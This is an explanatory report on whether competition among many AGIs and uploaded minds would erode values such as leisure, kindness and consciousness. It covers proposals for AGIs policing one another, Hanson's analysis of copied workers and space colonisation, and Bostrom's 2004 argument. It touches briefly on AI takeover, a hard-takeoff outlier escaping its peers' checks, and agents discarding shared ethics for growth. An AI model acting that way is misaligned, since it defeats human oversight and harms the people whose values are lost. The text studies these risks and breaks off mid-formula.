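# Would competition among many AGIs erode human values?

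## What the objection says and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do almost all the work that humans can do. Much of the worry about AGI is that one system, or one group of people with a system, might become so strong that nobody could overrule it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. That power could be a government, an AI, an alliance or an enforced moral code. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which many independent agents hold power and none can overrule the rest.

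Some writers on AGI have hoped for a multipolar world because it seems safer than one where a single agent takes over. Critics of that hope expect a bad result even if nobody ever takes over. They argue that, over a long enough time, competition favours the agents that put every resource into growth. Leisure, kindness and perhaps consciousness take resources to maintain, so they could wear away. Such a lasting loss is usually called value erosion.

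### Many AGIs as a check on one another

The hope is that many AGIs with roughly equal power would deter one another, because any one that tried to seize control would have to face all the others. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) included a community of AGIs among their recommendations. They wrote that if one member starts to go "off the rails", "its compatriots will be in a position to ...".

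They attached conditions. The AGIs must share roughly similar ethics, and policing works better if they can read much of what is in each other's minds. It also fails against what they call a hard takeoff, in which one member's intelligence shoots up while its ethics change, leaving the rest unable to respond. (They add that a lone outlier might still struggle to capture the resources that the others hold.)

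The science-fiction writer David Brin expressed the same hope in a blog post quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*. Brin wrote that ordinary humans would be most reassured to see "a great diversity of mega minds" competing under civil rules and keeping each other honest. He reasons that rivals easily spot the delusions that a mind can't reliably spot in itself. An early reply in the online discussion *Friendlier AI through politics* was that Brin's AIs already refrain from using force on each other, so somebody must first have solved a good part of the problem of building safe AI. Brin argued for the idea again in January 2026 in Imagining the Digital Future's *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*.

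Goertzel and Pitt credit the game theory behind their proposal to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. Omohundro's slides *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009) list three requirements for a social contract between humans and AIs. The participants must enforce it themselves. It must be stable against malicious members, accidental runaways, collusion and deception. And it must preserve cooperative human values, such as human rights and property rights. The third requirement is needed separately because a contract could be perfectly stable and preserve very little that anyone cares about.

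### The objection, premise by premise

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) sets out most of the objection in a couple of paragraphs, without aiming it at anyone in particular. Hutter, a computer scientist, imagines a society of AGIs and uploads (working copies of human minds run on computers) whose members start with many different goals. Computing power is limited, and those who want more tend to get more. They spread while the others perish, and before long the society consists mainly of agents whose goal is to compete for resources. These agents stop being hostile only when stopping benefits them. Hutter thought such a world would "likely neither be heaven nor hell" for its inhabitants, because the winners would enjoy the fight and the losers would hate it.

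As a numbered argument, the objection runs:

1. Many agents compete for limited resources.
2. Some of what people value costs resources to keep up and does not earn the cost back.
3. Agents that drop those values grow faster than agents that keep paying for them.
4. Nothing stops the faster growers: no authority, no agreement, and no defence behind which slower growers can live as they please.
5. So the costly values dwindle.

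Premise 2 doesn't apply to good behaviour that helps an agent compete, and plenty of good behaviour does. J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, argues that honesty benefits an agent in the long run and that agents who can recognise one another do well by cooperating, as simple reciprocating strategies did in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. If Hall is right, competition would spread honesty among AIs. But an AI that is honest because it benefits from honesty has no reason to be kind to someone who can offer nothing in return. According to the objection, competition threatens that kind of kindness, along with play and idle contemplation.

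Each premise has its own literature. Robin Hanson's work on copied minds and space colonisation, which comes next, bears mainly on scarcity (premise 1). Bostrom asks in a 2004 essay how much of what people value is costly in the sense of premise 2. Premise 3 is the most debated. The section on whether agents with good values must lose addresses it directly, and the sections on firms and states, natural selection, market experiments and mathematical models examine whether there is evidence that dropping such values speeds growth. The section on coordination and regulation covers premise 4. A separate section covers whether the conclusion would be bad if it came true.

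### Selection without biology

In this debate, fitness means how fast a type of agent multiplies or gains resources compared with other types. Calling a type fit doesn't praise it, since a joyless type that grows at 10% is fitter than a delightful one that grows at 9%.

Premises 2 and 3 describe natural selection in a general form. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions that together suffice for it: variation (members of the population differ), heredity (copies or offspring resemble what they came from) and differential reproduction (some variants leave more copies than others). None of these requires genes, sex or even death. Hall notes that a program may reproduce simply by being useful enough that people buy more of it. Though optimistic about machine morality, Hall expects that in the long run few AIs will lack motives that increase their numbers. A later section covers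 the dispute over how far Lewontin's conditions apply to real AI systems.

To see how selection works on resources, suppose every agent earns a 10% return each period. Type A reinvests all of it and grows by 10%. Type B spends a tenth of its return on things it values for their own sake, reinvests the rest and grows by 9%. B starts with 99% of all resources and A with 1%.

The ratio of A's resources to B's starts at 1/99. It grows by a factor of 1.10/1.09, or about 1.0092, each period, so after t periods it is (1/99) × (1.10/1.09)^t. A holds half the total resources when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.09), or about 503 periods. Going from half to 99% takes about another 503.

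| Periods elapsed | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 250 | 9% | 91% |
| 503 | 50% | 50% |
| 750 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,006 | 99% | 1% |

A's share grows slowly at first. After 100 periods A still has only one fortieth of the total, and a community of watchful AGIs might well see no reason to act against a small, peaceful, industrious minority. A's starting share matters less than one might guess. If A had begun with a millionth of all resources, it would still reach half after about 1,513 periods. The amount B spends matters a great deal. If B spent half its return and grew by 5%, A would need only about 99 periods to reach half, compared with about 5,050 if B spent a hundredth of its return.

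The 503 periods would last about five centuries if each period is a year, but less than ten years if agents can turn earnings into working copies of themselves within a week.

The example also assumes that A's advantage lasts. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that fast technological change interrupts selection, because what helps an agent compete at one level of technology may not help at the next. That may be why so many competitively wasteful practices survive today. Assadi worries that technological change could eventually slow or stop, which would give selection enough time to eliminate them. The example also leaves out any response by B. An agent with B's values could reinvest everything for a while, as A does, and spend later. This report discusses that strong reply in full later.

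### When a smaller share becomes a real loss

B gets richer throughout. By period 503 it owns more than six billion billion times what it started with, and it spends more on what it values than ever before. Someone who cares about the amount of good in the world, and not about each owner's share of the wealth, could see no problem here.

Nothing real grows like that for long, because resources are limited (premise 1). If the total stops growing and A keeps its edge, A can gain only what B loses, so B's decline from 99% to 1% becomes a decline in the amount it holds as well as in its share.

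The harshest version is the Malthusian outcome, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, in which population grows until the typical agent earns only enough to cover its running costs. Running one more copy of a software worker is profitable as long as the copy earns more than its hardware and electricity cost, so owners who want profit keep adding copies until an extra one would no longer make a profit. Assadi argues that today's incomes, which are far above subsistence, could be a brief interlude between the Malthusian age before the industrial revolution and another one after growth reaches its physical limits.

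Without a surplus, even small luxuries become dangerous. Suppose an agent that reinvests everything can now only just maintain its wealth. B still spends 1% of its wealth each period on what it values, the same fraction as when it was growing at 9%, so it shrinks by 1% each period. It loses half its wealth after about 69 periods and 99% after about 458.

### Giving up what everyone wants to keep

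So far, A has outgrown B without either agent changing its behaviour. Values can also erode when the agents stay the same but their behaviour changes. This happens through a collective action problem, in which each party does better for itself by acting one way, whatever the others do, yet all of them would prefer that nobody acted that way.

In a simple example, a hundred equal agents compete for a fixed amount of computing power, and each devotes a tenth of its effort to leisure. An agent that gives up leisure wins a larger share, so each has a reason to do so. Once they all have, each still holds a hundredth of the computing power, but none has any leisure. They all still value leisure, but any agent that returned to it alone would lose part of its share.

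Assadi's historical case, the spread of farming, mixes both processes. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Probably few would have chosen the change for everyone, but nobody was in a position to make that choice.

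AI agents can already get into collective action problems. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies populations of AI agents that compete for a limited shared resource, where too much demand at once overloads the system. The researchers separately varied the mix of underlying models, whether individual agents learned from experience, whether the agents formed groups, and how scarce the resource was. When the resource was scarce, a more diverse mix of models and individual learning both made overload worse, while group formation reduced it. When the resource was plentiful, the same diversity and learning brought overload close to zero. This is decent evidence that capable agents can do badly as a group when resources are scarce, but it isn't evidence of selection, because the researchers didn't vary reproduction.

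### Neither a takeover nor a loss of jobs

In an AI takeover, one agent or coalition defeats everyone else, but value erosion can happen without anyone being defeated. Type A in the example attacks nobody and breaks no rule, so values could erode even if the checks that Brin and Goertzel hoped for worked perfectly. Those checks could even hinder a remedy, because if no one can overrule anyone else, no one can order the fast growers to slow down. The AGIs could still agree to restrain any member that drops the shared ethics, and Goertzel and Pitt's community, with its common values and readable minds, comes close to that. But the members would then have to police peaceful growth as well as attempts to seize power, which is a much larger job.

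Assadi calls the broader possibility an evolutionary future, meaning one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Assadi sets it beside the two alternatives that most writers discuss, human extinction and takeover by AI. Assadi reserves the term for what uncontrolled competition does if humanity avoids near-term extinction, since the definition might otherwise seem too broad: nuclear war, for example, is also partly a failure of collective action. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as firms competing for customers under laws that a society chose, does not by itself count. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and it amounts to value erosion only if it permanently destroys much of what people care about.

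Unemployment is a separate worry from the erosion of values. Machines might take every human job while people own the machines, live well and keep all their values, and values might erode in a society like Hutter's, where everyone is an AGI or an upload and they all work hard. Hall's reassurance about jobs illustrates the difference. Hall argues that even very productive AIs would have a reason to trade with people, using the example of a skilled worker who makes eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour and a slow neighbour who makes one of either. In an eight-hour day the neighbour makes eight doohickeys and trades them for twelve widgets, four more than the neighbour could have made alone, and the skilled worker saves half an hour. But even if every trade benefits both of them, the neighbour's share of their total wealth will fall if the skilled worker reinvests every gain and the neighbour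 spends some on an evening off.

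## Hanson on copied minds, falling wages and space colonisation, 1994 to 2016

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, has written since 1994 about what happens to an economy once people can copy workers like software. He concludes that copying would push wages down to subsistence, as in Malthus's theory, even while the economy booms, and that selection would again shape human values. In a separate paper on space colonisation, he describes a race that leaves the winners few resources for anything except speed.

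### Copying until wages meet costs

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that researchers learn to upload a human brain before they learn to write human-level AI from scratch. They would need good models of small brain units, such as cells or synapses, and a scan of how those units connect in one particular brain. They would not need to know how the whole brain thinks. Hanson compares uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

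A human worker takes decades to raise and train, but a copy of a trained upload can start work as soon as a factory builds its hardware. A lender can pay for the hardware and collect repayments from the copy's wages. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is indifferent to having copies around and agrees to a new one whenever that copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. A few such lawyers are enough to lower wages for the whole profession, unless they collude.

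As an invented example of how far wages would fall, suppose clients always spend $100 million a year on contract law, and 1,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 each. Running an upload costs $10,000 a year, including repayments on its hardware. An uploaded lawyer, Ann, agrees to more copies as long as each has $2,000 a year left after these costs. The number of copies grows until the wage falls to $12,000. By then there are about 8,300 lawyers, and the humans have had to find another source of income.

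If Ben, who is just as able but content with $500 left over, also makes copies of himself, they push the wage down to $10,500. Ann won't make copies at that wage, so Bens replace the existing Anns as they retire. The profession ends up with about 9,500 lawyers, each earning about a tenth of the old wage. Nearly all of them are copies of Ben, so his modest tastes become the norm in the profession even though no one has changed their mind.

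### Why values would start to evolve again

Like Assadi, Hanson thinks rapid change holds back selection on human values today, because human generations are too long for selection to keep up. Copying minds removes this delay and makes inheritance much more reliable, since a copy starts with exactly the values of its original, while children often reject those of their parents. Investors would speed up selection further by seeking out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", whose copies would be the most likely to repay their loans.

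Over many rounds of copying, selection favours uploads who treat new copies, new skills and even leisure as investments, and who choose whichever brings their lineage the best long-term return. These need not be the poorest or most prolific uploads. Those who are shy about copying lose ground, but so eventually do those who copy themselves just because they like having copies, since they spend money on copies that don't earn it back. Leisure survives to the extent that it makes a worker more productive, while "frills" that don't pay for themselves disappear.

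Hanson expects children to become rare, because raising one costs far more than copying an adult. He also expects attitudes to death to change. Some risky ventures pay well on average even though the copy that attempts them will probably run out of money and lose its hardware. An upload who regards that as death can't take such chances, unlike one who regards it as no worse than forgetting a drunken party.

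The wage half of this argument is strong because it depends on little more than supply and demand, cheap copying and a few people willing to be copied. The claim about values is less certain, and Hanson points out a limit to it. The dominant values would at first be those of the most extreme early uploads, and after that they could change only as fast as people's values drift with age or adapt to harsh conditions. Uploads would therefore keep values that some human could hold. This limit doesn't apply to AGIs whose designers can rewrite their goals.

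Hanson's prediction that uploaded brains would arrive before human-level AI now looks wrong. In io9's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, which came out before the 2016 book, Hanson estimated that AI would need two to four centuries to match people at most tasks. AI has since advanced far faster than that, and nobody has uploaded a human brain. But the wage argument also applies to AGIs, because it only requires workers that can be copied cheaply.

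### Machines that first help workers and then replace them

The 1994 essay has no equations. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, first circulated in 1998, puts similar reasoning into a standard growth model. Its machine workers may be uploads or any other AI able to do human jobs. The main equation is:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U

Y is the economy's output and A is its general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. The exponents α, β and γ set how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of H, human labour, and U, the labour of machines that can substitute for people.

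Because the inputs multiply one another, adding computers makes each worker more productive. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output added by one more unit of labour, αY/L. While there are no machine workers, L equals H, so wages rise whenever output grows faster than the population.

Within L, however, humans and machines add together, so a machine worker can directly replace a human. Investors can use the same hardware as an ordinary computer or as a machine worker, and they choose whichever pays more. To be worth buying, hardware must earn enough to cover interest and the steady fall in its own price. That required return shrinks as computers get cheaper. At first it is well above the human wage, so nobody builds machine workers. Investors start building them when the falling return meets the rising wage. After that, if wages were above the required return, investors would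 build more machine workers until the difference disappeared, so wages fall as fast as computer prices.

Hanson works this through with computer prices that halve every two years and a human population that grows by 1.5% a year:

| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months |
| Wages | rise about 2.8% a year | halve every two years |

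The equations imply that the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, faster than output grows, so output per worker falls even as the economy booms. Human wages could still rise if people will pay extra for services from a human. Humans who keep a constant share of all capital rapidly get richer, whatever happens to their wages.

The switch is sudden here because machines become able to do every human job at the same price. In another version, humans have a bigger advantage in some jobs than in others, and machines take over one type of job after another. Even then, under one set of assumptions, the share of job types done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

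### Two centuries of rising wages

Malthus's prediction failed in the industrial world, where wages have risen for about two hundred years. An obvious objection to Hanson's prediction of falling wages is that they could keep rising.

In the mailing-list post *Re: Uploaded memories*, Hanson (1999) answers by comparing how fast the economy and the population can grow. For thousands of years the economy doubled about every 900 years. People could multiply much faster than that, so extra output went into feeding more people and incomes stayed near subsistence. More recently the economy has doubled about every 15 years, which is faster than people can produce highly trained children, so income per person has risen. Uploads would let the population outgrow the economy again, because factories could make copies faster than even an economy that doubled every year could grow.

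People in rich countries also choose to have fewer children than they could afford. Hanson replies that not everyone does. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century, and a group that keeps growing at that rate eventually outnumbers everyone else. This argument is less convincing for humans than for uploads, since children can leave the Hutterites and adopt their neighbours' habits.

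Hanson's 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds a physical limit on income growth. If income doubled only once a century, in a million years it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, but the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter, and that people could go on getting richer in simulated worlds. But simulations need hardware too, so, as a reader replied under Caplan's post, people would eventually have to choose between running more minds and giving the existing ones better worlds. The limit means that incomes can't outrun a growing population forever, though a population that stopped growing could stay rich.

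The essay's title refers to the present. Hanson argues that people today are rich enough that they suffer little for holding false beliefs or pursuing values that don't help them survive or reproduce. Their poorer ancestors could not live this way, and their poorer descendants won't be able to either, though Hanson expects those descendants to be "basically happy". Almost 15 years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson admitted having given little thought to how painful the return to stronger selection might be.

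### The race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) analyses how selection would act on colonists spreading between the stars. He wrote it partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but later writers on value erosion have been more interested in what it implies about our descendants.

The colonists send out "seeds", which may be anything able to start a colony. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, builds up resources there and launches more seeds. The model makes these assumptions:

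- Colonists start with varied values, or values that can change, and no authority controls what they do.
- Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it.
- Nothing travels faster than light.
- Technology has stopped improving, and every colony has the same technology.
- Seeds travel in many separate hops, and some perish on the way.
- The process has gone on long enough for selection to decide who is at the front.

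Suppose a colony has resources R when it launches its seeds, each seed uses C of them, and on average one in A seeds survives the trip. The expected number of survivors is R/(C × A). Hanson shows that at the front of the colonisation wave this number settles at exactly one, however many seeds each colony sends.

To see why, suppose that two of each colony's seeds survived on average. Some colonists could then launch earlier, when they had built only half as many seeds, and still average one survivor. They would pull ahead and claim the best oases. Others could do the same until every colony averaged only one surviving seed. A colony at the front might launch a million seeds, but all that growth would only replace the ones that perish.

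Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use up the resources that give fast growth and ignore those that would yield growth too slowly, such as most of a star's light. Colonists who fall behind the front keep its values and hurry after it, so few stay to build anything lasting.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a plain-language version of the argument, Hanson (2008) says that leading colonists would devote few resources to luxuries but could still find value and happiness in their lives. Hanson claims only a 5% or greater chance that his demanding assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations, which gives selection time to work.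 Long-range settlement would involve few generations, and colonists might behave differently. Hanson also concedes that slower waves of colonists with other values might follow the first and use what it left.

Property rights would change the outcome more than anything else. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that neighbouring colonists could enforce them. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that the resources needed to catch a cheat rise roughly exponentially with the cheat's lead, and that a region which restrained its colonists would fear falling behind its neighbours. The 2008 version adds that a central government could prevent the race if it acted early. While the economy around Earth is still growing fast, it can overtake and overrun anyone who leaves without permission. It loses that ability once growth slows and enough varied colonists are far enough away.

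### Hanson's own verdict

Hanson doesn't regard the upload world as a disaster. Wages fall, but total wealth rises, so it is possible to make almost everyone better off. An ordinary person with diverse investments, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and keep getting richer. But people who own only their ability to work would depend on charity or redistribution.

Hanson thinks most uploads would be glad to exist, because those who value life even when it is hard would agree to more copies. He would rather accept uploads than restrict them, but if politicians must act, he would prefer a tax on uploads, with compensation for the losers, to a ban on copying. Without a world government or strong treaties, a ban would only delay uploads until some country allowed them. Computers would be cheaper by then, so the change would be more sudden and the first few uploads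 would have a bigger lead.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes this world in detail, using "em" (short for emulation) for an upload. Once developers have 1,000 scanned people to choose from and 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Ems might work 12 hours a day, and most would be short-lived copies made for a single task. They would spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds and need never be hungry or ill. Hanson thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, but they may well have weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting.

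In a 2016 review on Econlib, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson claims that most ems would have good lives, partly because employers in advanced economies rarely use pain to motivate workers. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if employers did this, and that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union used pain freely on people who couldn't leave. This is a serious problem for Hanson's conclusion, because the argument that uploads would be glad to exist works only if they can refuse to make copies. Hanson himself warned in the 1994 essay that pirates might steal a mind and torture millions of copies into working.

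### Minimum wages and limits on copying

If low wages cause the harm, governments could ban them. Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes debated this by email in 2006. Hughes favoured minimum wages, redistribution from rich to poor and limits on copying. He also suggested a law requiring every upload to spend at least 30% of its computing time on unpaid personal enrichment. Such a law would protect leisure directly, because an upload could not gain an advantage by giving it up.

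Hanson replied that raising wages a lot would prevent most uploads from ever existing, which would be a moral loss if their lives would have been worth living. He also doubted that the rules would be obeyed, because the further a legal wage rises above the market wage, the more people gain by evading it and the harsher enforcement has to be. He guessed that regulation could raise upload wages at most tenfold, perhaps from $1 a year to $10.

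In the io9 interview, Hanson added that a minimum wage would disadvantage any jurisdiction that enacted it, and that businesspeople could evade it by using hidden copies of themselves. Ems would flourish in the few places that welcomed them, and those places would soon dominate the world. Hanson suggests that an em economy could double every month, making it about 4,000 times larger after a year, so a country that held back for even that long would be tiny by comparison.

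This is a good argument against regulation by a single country, but it doesn't apply to global rules. Hanson accepts in *The Age of Em* that strong global coordination could limit copying and keep wages up. Finding hidden copies would take intensive surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage.

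## Bostrom's 2004 argument that competition could remove everything of value

Hanson expects uploads to keep recognisably human values and mostly to be glad they exist. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) also starts from cheap, unlimited copying, but describes a worse possibility, in which competition might keep producing more intelligent and complicated forms of life until none of them has any experiences, or any worth having. Bostrom argues that if competition is heading that way, only a singleton could prevent it.

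A draft of the 2004 argument circulated in 2001, and Bostrom published an eleven-step outline of it in *Existential Risks* (2002). That paper surveys the ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. Bostrom calls the sudden disasters "bangs" and the slow ones "whimpers", and the first whimper he lists is the erosion of human values by evolution.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

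Evolution has turned simple replicators into animals with minds and language. More recently, technology and social organisation have let people live longer and made them much richer. According to what Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, this record gives us good reason to expect that evolution will keep producing good outcomes.

One objection is that the progress so far may have been luck, and that an observation selection effect could be hiding this. This bias arises because only living observers can collect evidence. Suppose that life starts on a million planets. On an optimistic hypothesis, it produces intelligent observers on 900,000 of them. On a pessimistic one, it dies out before that on 99.9% of them, so only 1,000 planets ever have observers. Either way, every observer looks back on an unbroken series of successes, because the planets where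 life failed have no observers. Both hypotheses predict the history we see, so it gives us no reason to prefer either.

Bostrom admits in *Existential Risks* that the theory of these effects still needs a lot of basic work. The effect also covers only the steps that had to happen before anyone could ask the question. It can't explain away the gains of recent centuries, because people would still have been here to notice if lifespans and incomes had never risen, so he needs a separate explanation for those gains.

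Bostrom relies more on a second objection, that a trend can hold for a long time and then reverse. He sets aside sudden extinction and futures in which life becomes simpler. He asks whether the world could keep getting more complex and still lose everything people value.

### Minds in pieces, and minds that only work

Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers" begins with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Researchers learn to separate out parts of an uploaded mind, such as those for arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which encourages owners to standardise them. An upload can then buy time on an arithmetic module to do its accounts and hire a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it hands over its personal decisions to an executive module that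 has scanned its goals. Uploads who insist on doing everything themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, enjoy it but are less efficient, and they lose out over time.

This process may leave nothing like a human mind, only single modules, vast colonies of modules and other strange designs. Bostrom compares the colonies to corporations and states, which contain conscious people but which most of us assume are not conscious themselves. We close them down without regret when they no longer do anyone any good. A society made up entirely of such things could be extremely rich and have nobody to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a mind made of silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons, but he would consider it a disaster if those machines felt nothing.

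Much depends on how easily minds can be divided into separate modules. A mathematics module might have to be tailored to the language module, and both to the executive module, in which case the most efficient unit could still be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no reason to be confident of it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains that can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data. He points to the economics of the firm, which goes back to a 1937 paper by Ronald Coase, as relevant background. A firm keeps a task in-house when finding and checking an outside supplier would cost more than the supplier saves, and an upload would face the same choice about whether to outsource parts of its thinking.

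The step from outsourcing to the loss of consciousness is weaker because nobody knows which arrangements of modules would be conscious. A colony of unconscious modules might have experiences, just as a brain made of unconscious neurons does.

"All-Work-And-No-Fun" avoids this difficulty because the workers stay conscious. In this scenario, the fittest way to live is constant, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship because the inclination towards them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help anyone in future. Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for a flourishing life, if they keep both consciousness and an interest in such things.

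### Why people can afford their hobbies now

To the objection that competition hasn't stopped people from playing, joking and making art, Bostrom replies that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning our inherited desires haven't caught up with our circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Very few men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and an urge to look after children, which were enough to make people reproduce until contraception existed.

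If technology and society stopped changing, Bostrom expects that selection would close the gap. People might come to want descendants for their own sake, or to feel an instinctive disgust at birth control. A culture that opposed birth control could spread faster than any gene. He cites a 2001 twin study by K. M. Kirk in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of education, and Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions. Such differences change a population's values only if children take after their parents, but Bostrom also cites evidence that genes influence how many children people have.

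Bostrom also attributes the prosperity of the last two centuries partly to disequilibrium. Like Hanson, he expects uploads to bring incomes back near subsistence. A welfare state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them all copy themselves freely couldn't prevent this, because it would soon go bankrupt. Moving into space would only delay the problem. Even if colonists spread in every direction at the speed of light, they would gain resources at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed, and an exponentially growing population would always overtake that.

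This is a good argument that present comforts may be temporary. It leaves open whether the things people value would be a handicap in the next equilibrium, and the essay has no direct evidence about that.

### Could art survive as advertising?

Disequilibrium can't fully explain art and play, because people already did many such "useless" things in the Pleistocene, before farming began. Biologists have another explanation, costly signalling. A peacock's tail is such a burden that only a fit bird can carry a big one, so a peahen that prefers big tails gets a fit mate. The waste makes the signal hard to fake. If future agents also need to prove their qualities to one another, music, jokes or even consciousness might survive as signals.

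Bostrom doubts that extravagant displays would preserve what we value. Much of the display in nature exists to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. They might also have more efficient ways to prove themselves. A bank already prefers a customer's financial records to the sight of an expensive watch, and an auditor able to inspect a mind directly could vouch for its abilities with far fewer resources than a display would take. An extravagant display may also have no value in itself. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth.

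Readers questioned the claim about auditors in *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's later book. One asked why men don't already attract women with an accounting firm's certificate of their wealth, fitness and social skills. Others answered that the first man to try it would look weird, and that buying art shows culture as well as money, while showing someone a bank statement suggests poor social skills. These are fair points about humans, but they apply less to agents that can examine each other's code.

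The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more hopeful about what selection might reward. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he agrees that a future without reproductive competition would probably be unstable, because a single lineage that kept multiplying would bring competition back for everyone. But he suggests that sexual selection among superintelligent AIs might favour great artistic taste or benevolence, and that selection between groups might favour loyalty and companionship. AIs that reproduced by copying themselves would have no mates but could still form groups, so loyalty seems more likely to survive than artistic taste.

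### Extinction and a shrinking share

Eudaemonic agents could lose in two ways. More efficient rivals might take their resources until the eudaemonic agents die out, as usually happens to a species that loses to a competitor. Or they might keep everything they own, perhaps forever, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom doubts that they could defend their property indefinitely, but he argues that the result would be a disaster even if they could.

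His reason is the lost opportunity. Suppose 1,000 galaxies are within reach, and eudaemonic agents own one of them when the race for the others begins. Perfect property rights let them keep that galaxy, but growth-maximisers reach the other 999 first and use them only for more growth. As a result, 99.9% of the good the eudaemonic agents could have created will never exist.

Bostrom had been less sure of this two years earlier. In *Existential Risks*, he wrote that a shrinking share "may or may not qualify as a whimper", depending on how much potential is lost. In the 2004 essay, he also acknowledges that growth-maximisers might increase total resources, in which case eudaemonic agents could end up with more even as their share falls. His example is robots that own property but feel nothing. The loss therefore depends on how much eudaemonic agents end up with, compared with what they could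 have had. A falling share is bad if the total is fixed, as in the example of the galaxies, but may be harmless if the growth-maximisers are creating wealth that would not otherwise exist.

### Stopping growth-maximisers from arising

Bostrom disagrees with anyone who might feel that the winners of such a contest would deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, he argues, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that wouldn't make its victory a good thing. He also thinks we could control evolution, either by stopping growth-maximisers from appearing or by changing the conditions so that eudaemonic agents become the fit ones.

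Random mutations would be easy to stop. Error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes negligible, and an upload can check that a copy is identical to the original before running it. Engineers could also encrypt a replicator's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy it. But agents can acquire new aims without copying errors, by combining modules in new ways, installing new abilities, growing up and picking up ideas from one another. To rule out every surprise, a society might have to ban experiments, self-improvement and social change. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself.

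Prevention also comes too late if the original population already includes growth-maximisers. Bostrom is sure that some people alive today would upload if they could, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure to get ahead. Even a few would be enough, because they would multiply. He sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. This argument applies better to uploads than to AGIs, because designers choose the first AGIs' goals and could in principle leave growth-maximisers out, though every designer would have to do so.

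He therefore keeps prevention only as a supporting measure, such as a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. A later blog post, *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023), gives prevention a larger role. It recommends keeping the population of AIs as small as possible, ideally with a singleton that shares human values, or failing that, with a few models running the whole economy.

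### Taxes, subsidies and bans

A fitness function describes how well each type of agent multiplies in a given environment. Laws and customs are part of that environment, so changing them changes which types are fit. Bostrom rejects the complaint that such a policy would prop up the weak, because who counts as strong already depends partly on how society is set up.

Banning outsourcing would be the simplest policy, but it would be expensive because, in this scenario, outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. For example, a tax equal to 10% of a task's value would discourage outsourcing where it saves 2% but not where it saves 50%.

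The two types of agent from the opening example show how large a tax on growth-maximisers might have to be. Type A reinvests its whole 10% return. Type B spends a tenth of its return on things it values and grows by 9%. Now suppose that a government taxes A's return at a rate τ and gives the money to B, which reinvests it. If B holds a share b of all resources, the growth rates are:

A: 0.10 × (1 − τ)

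B: 0.09 + 0.10 × τ × (1 − b)/b

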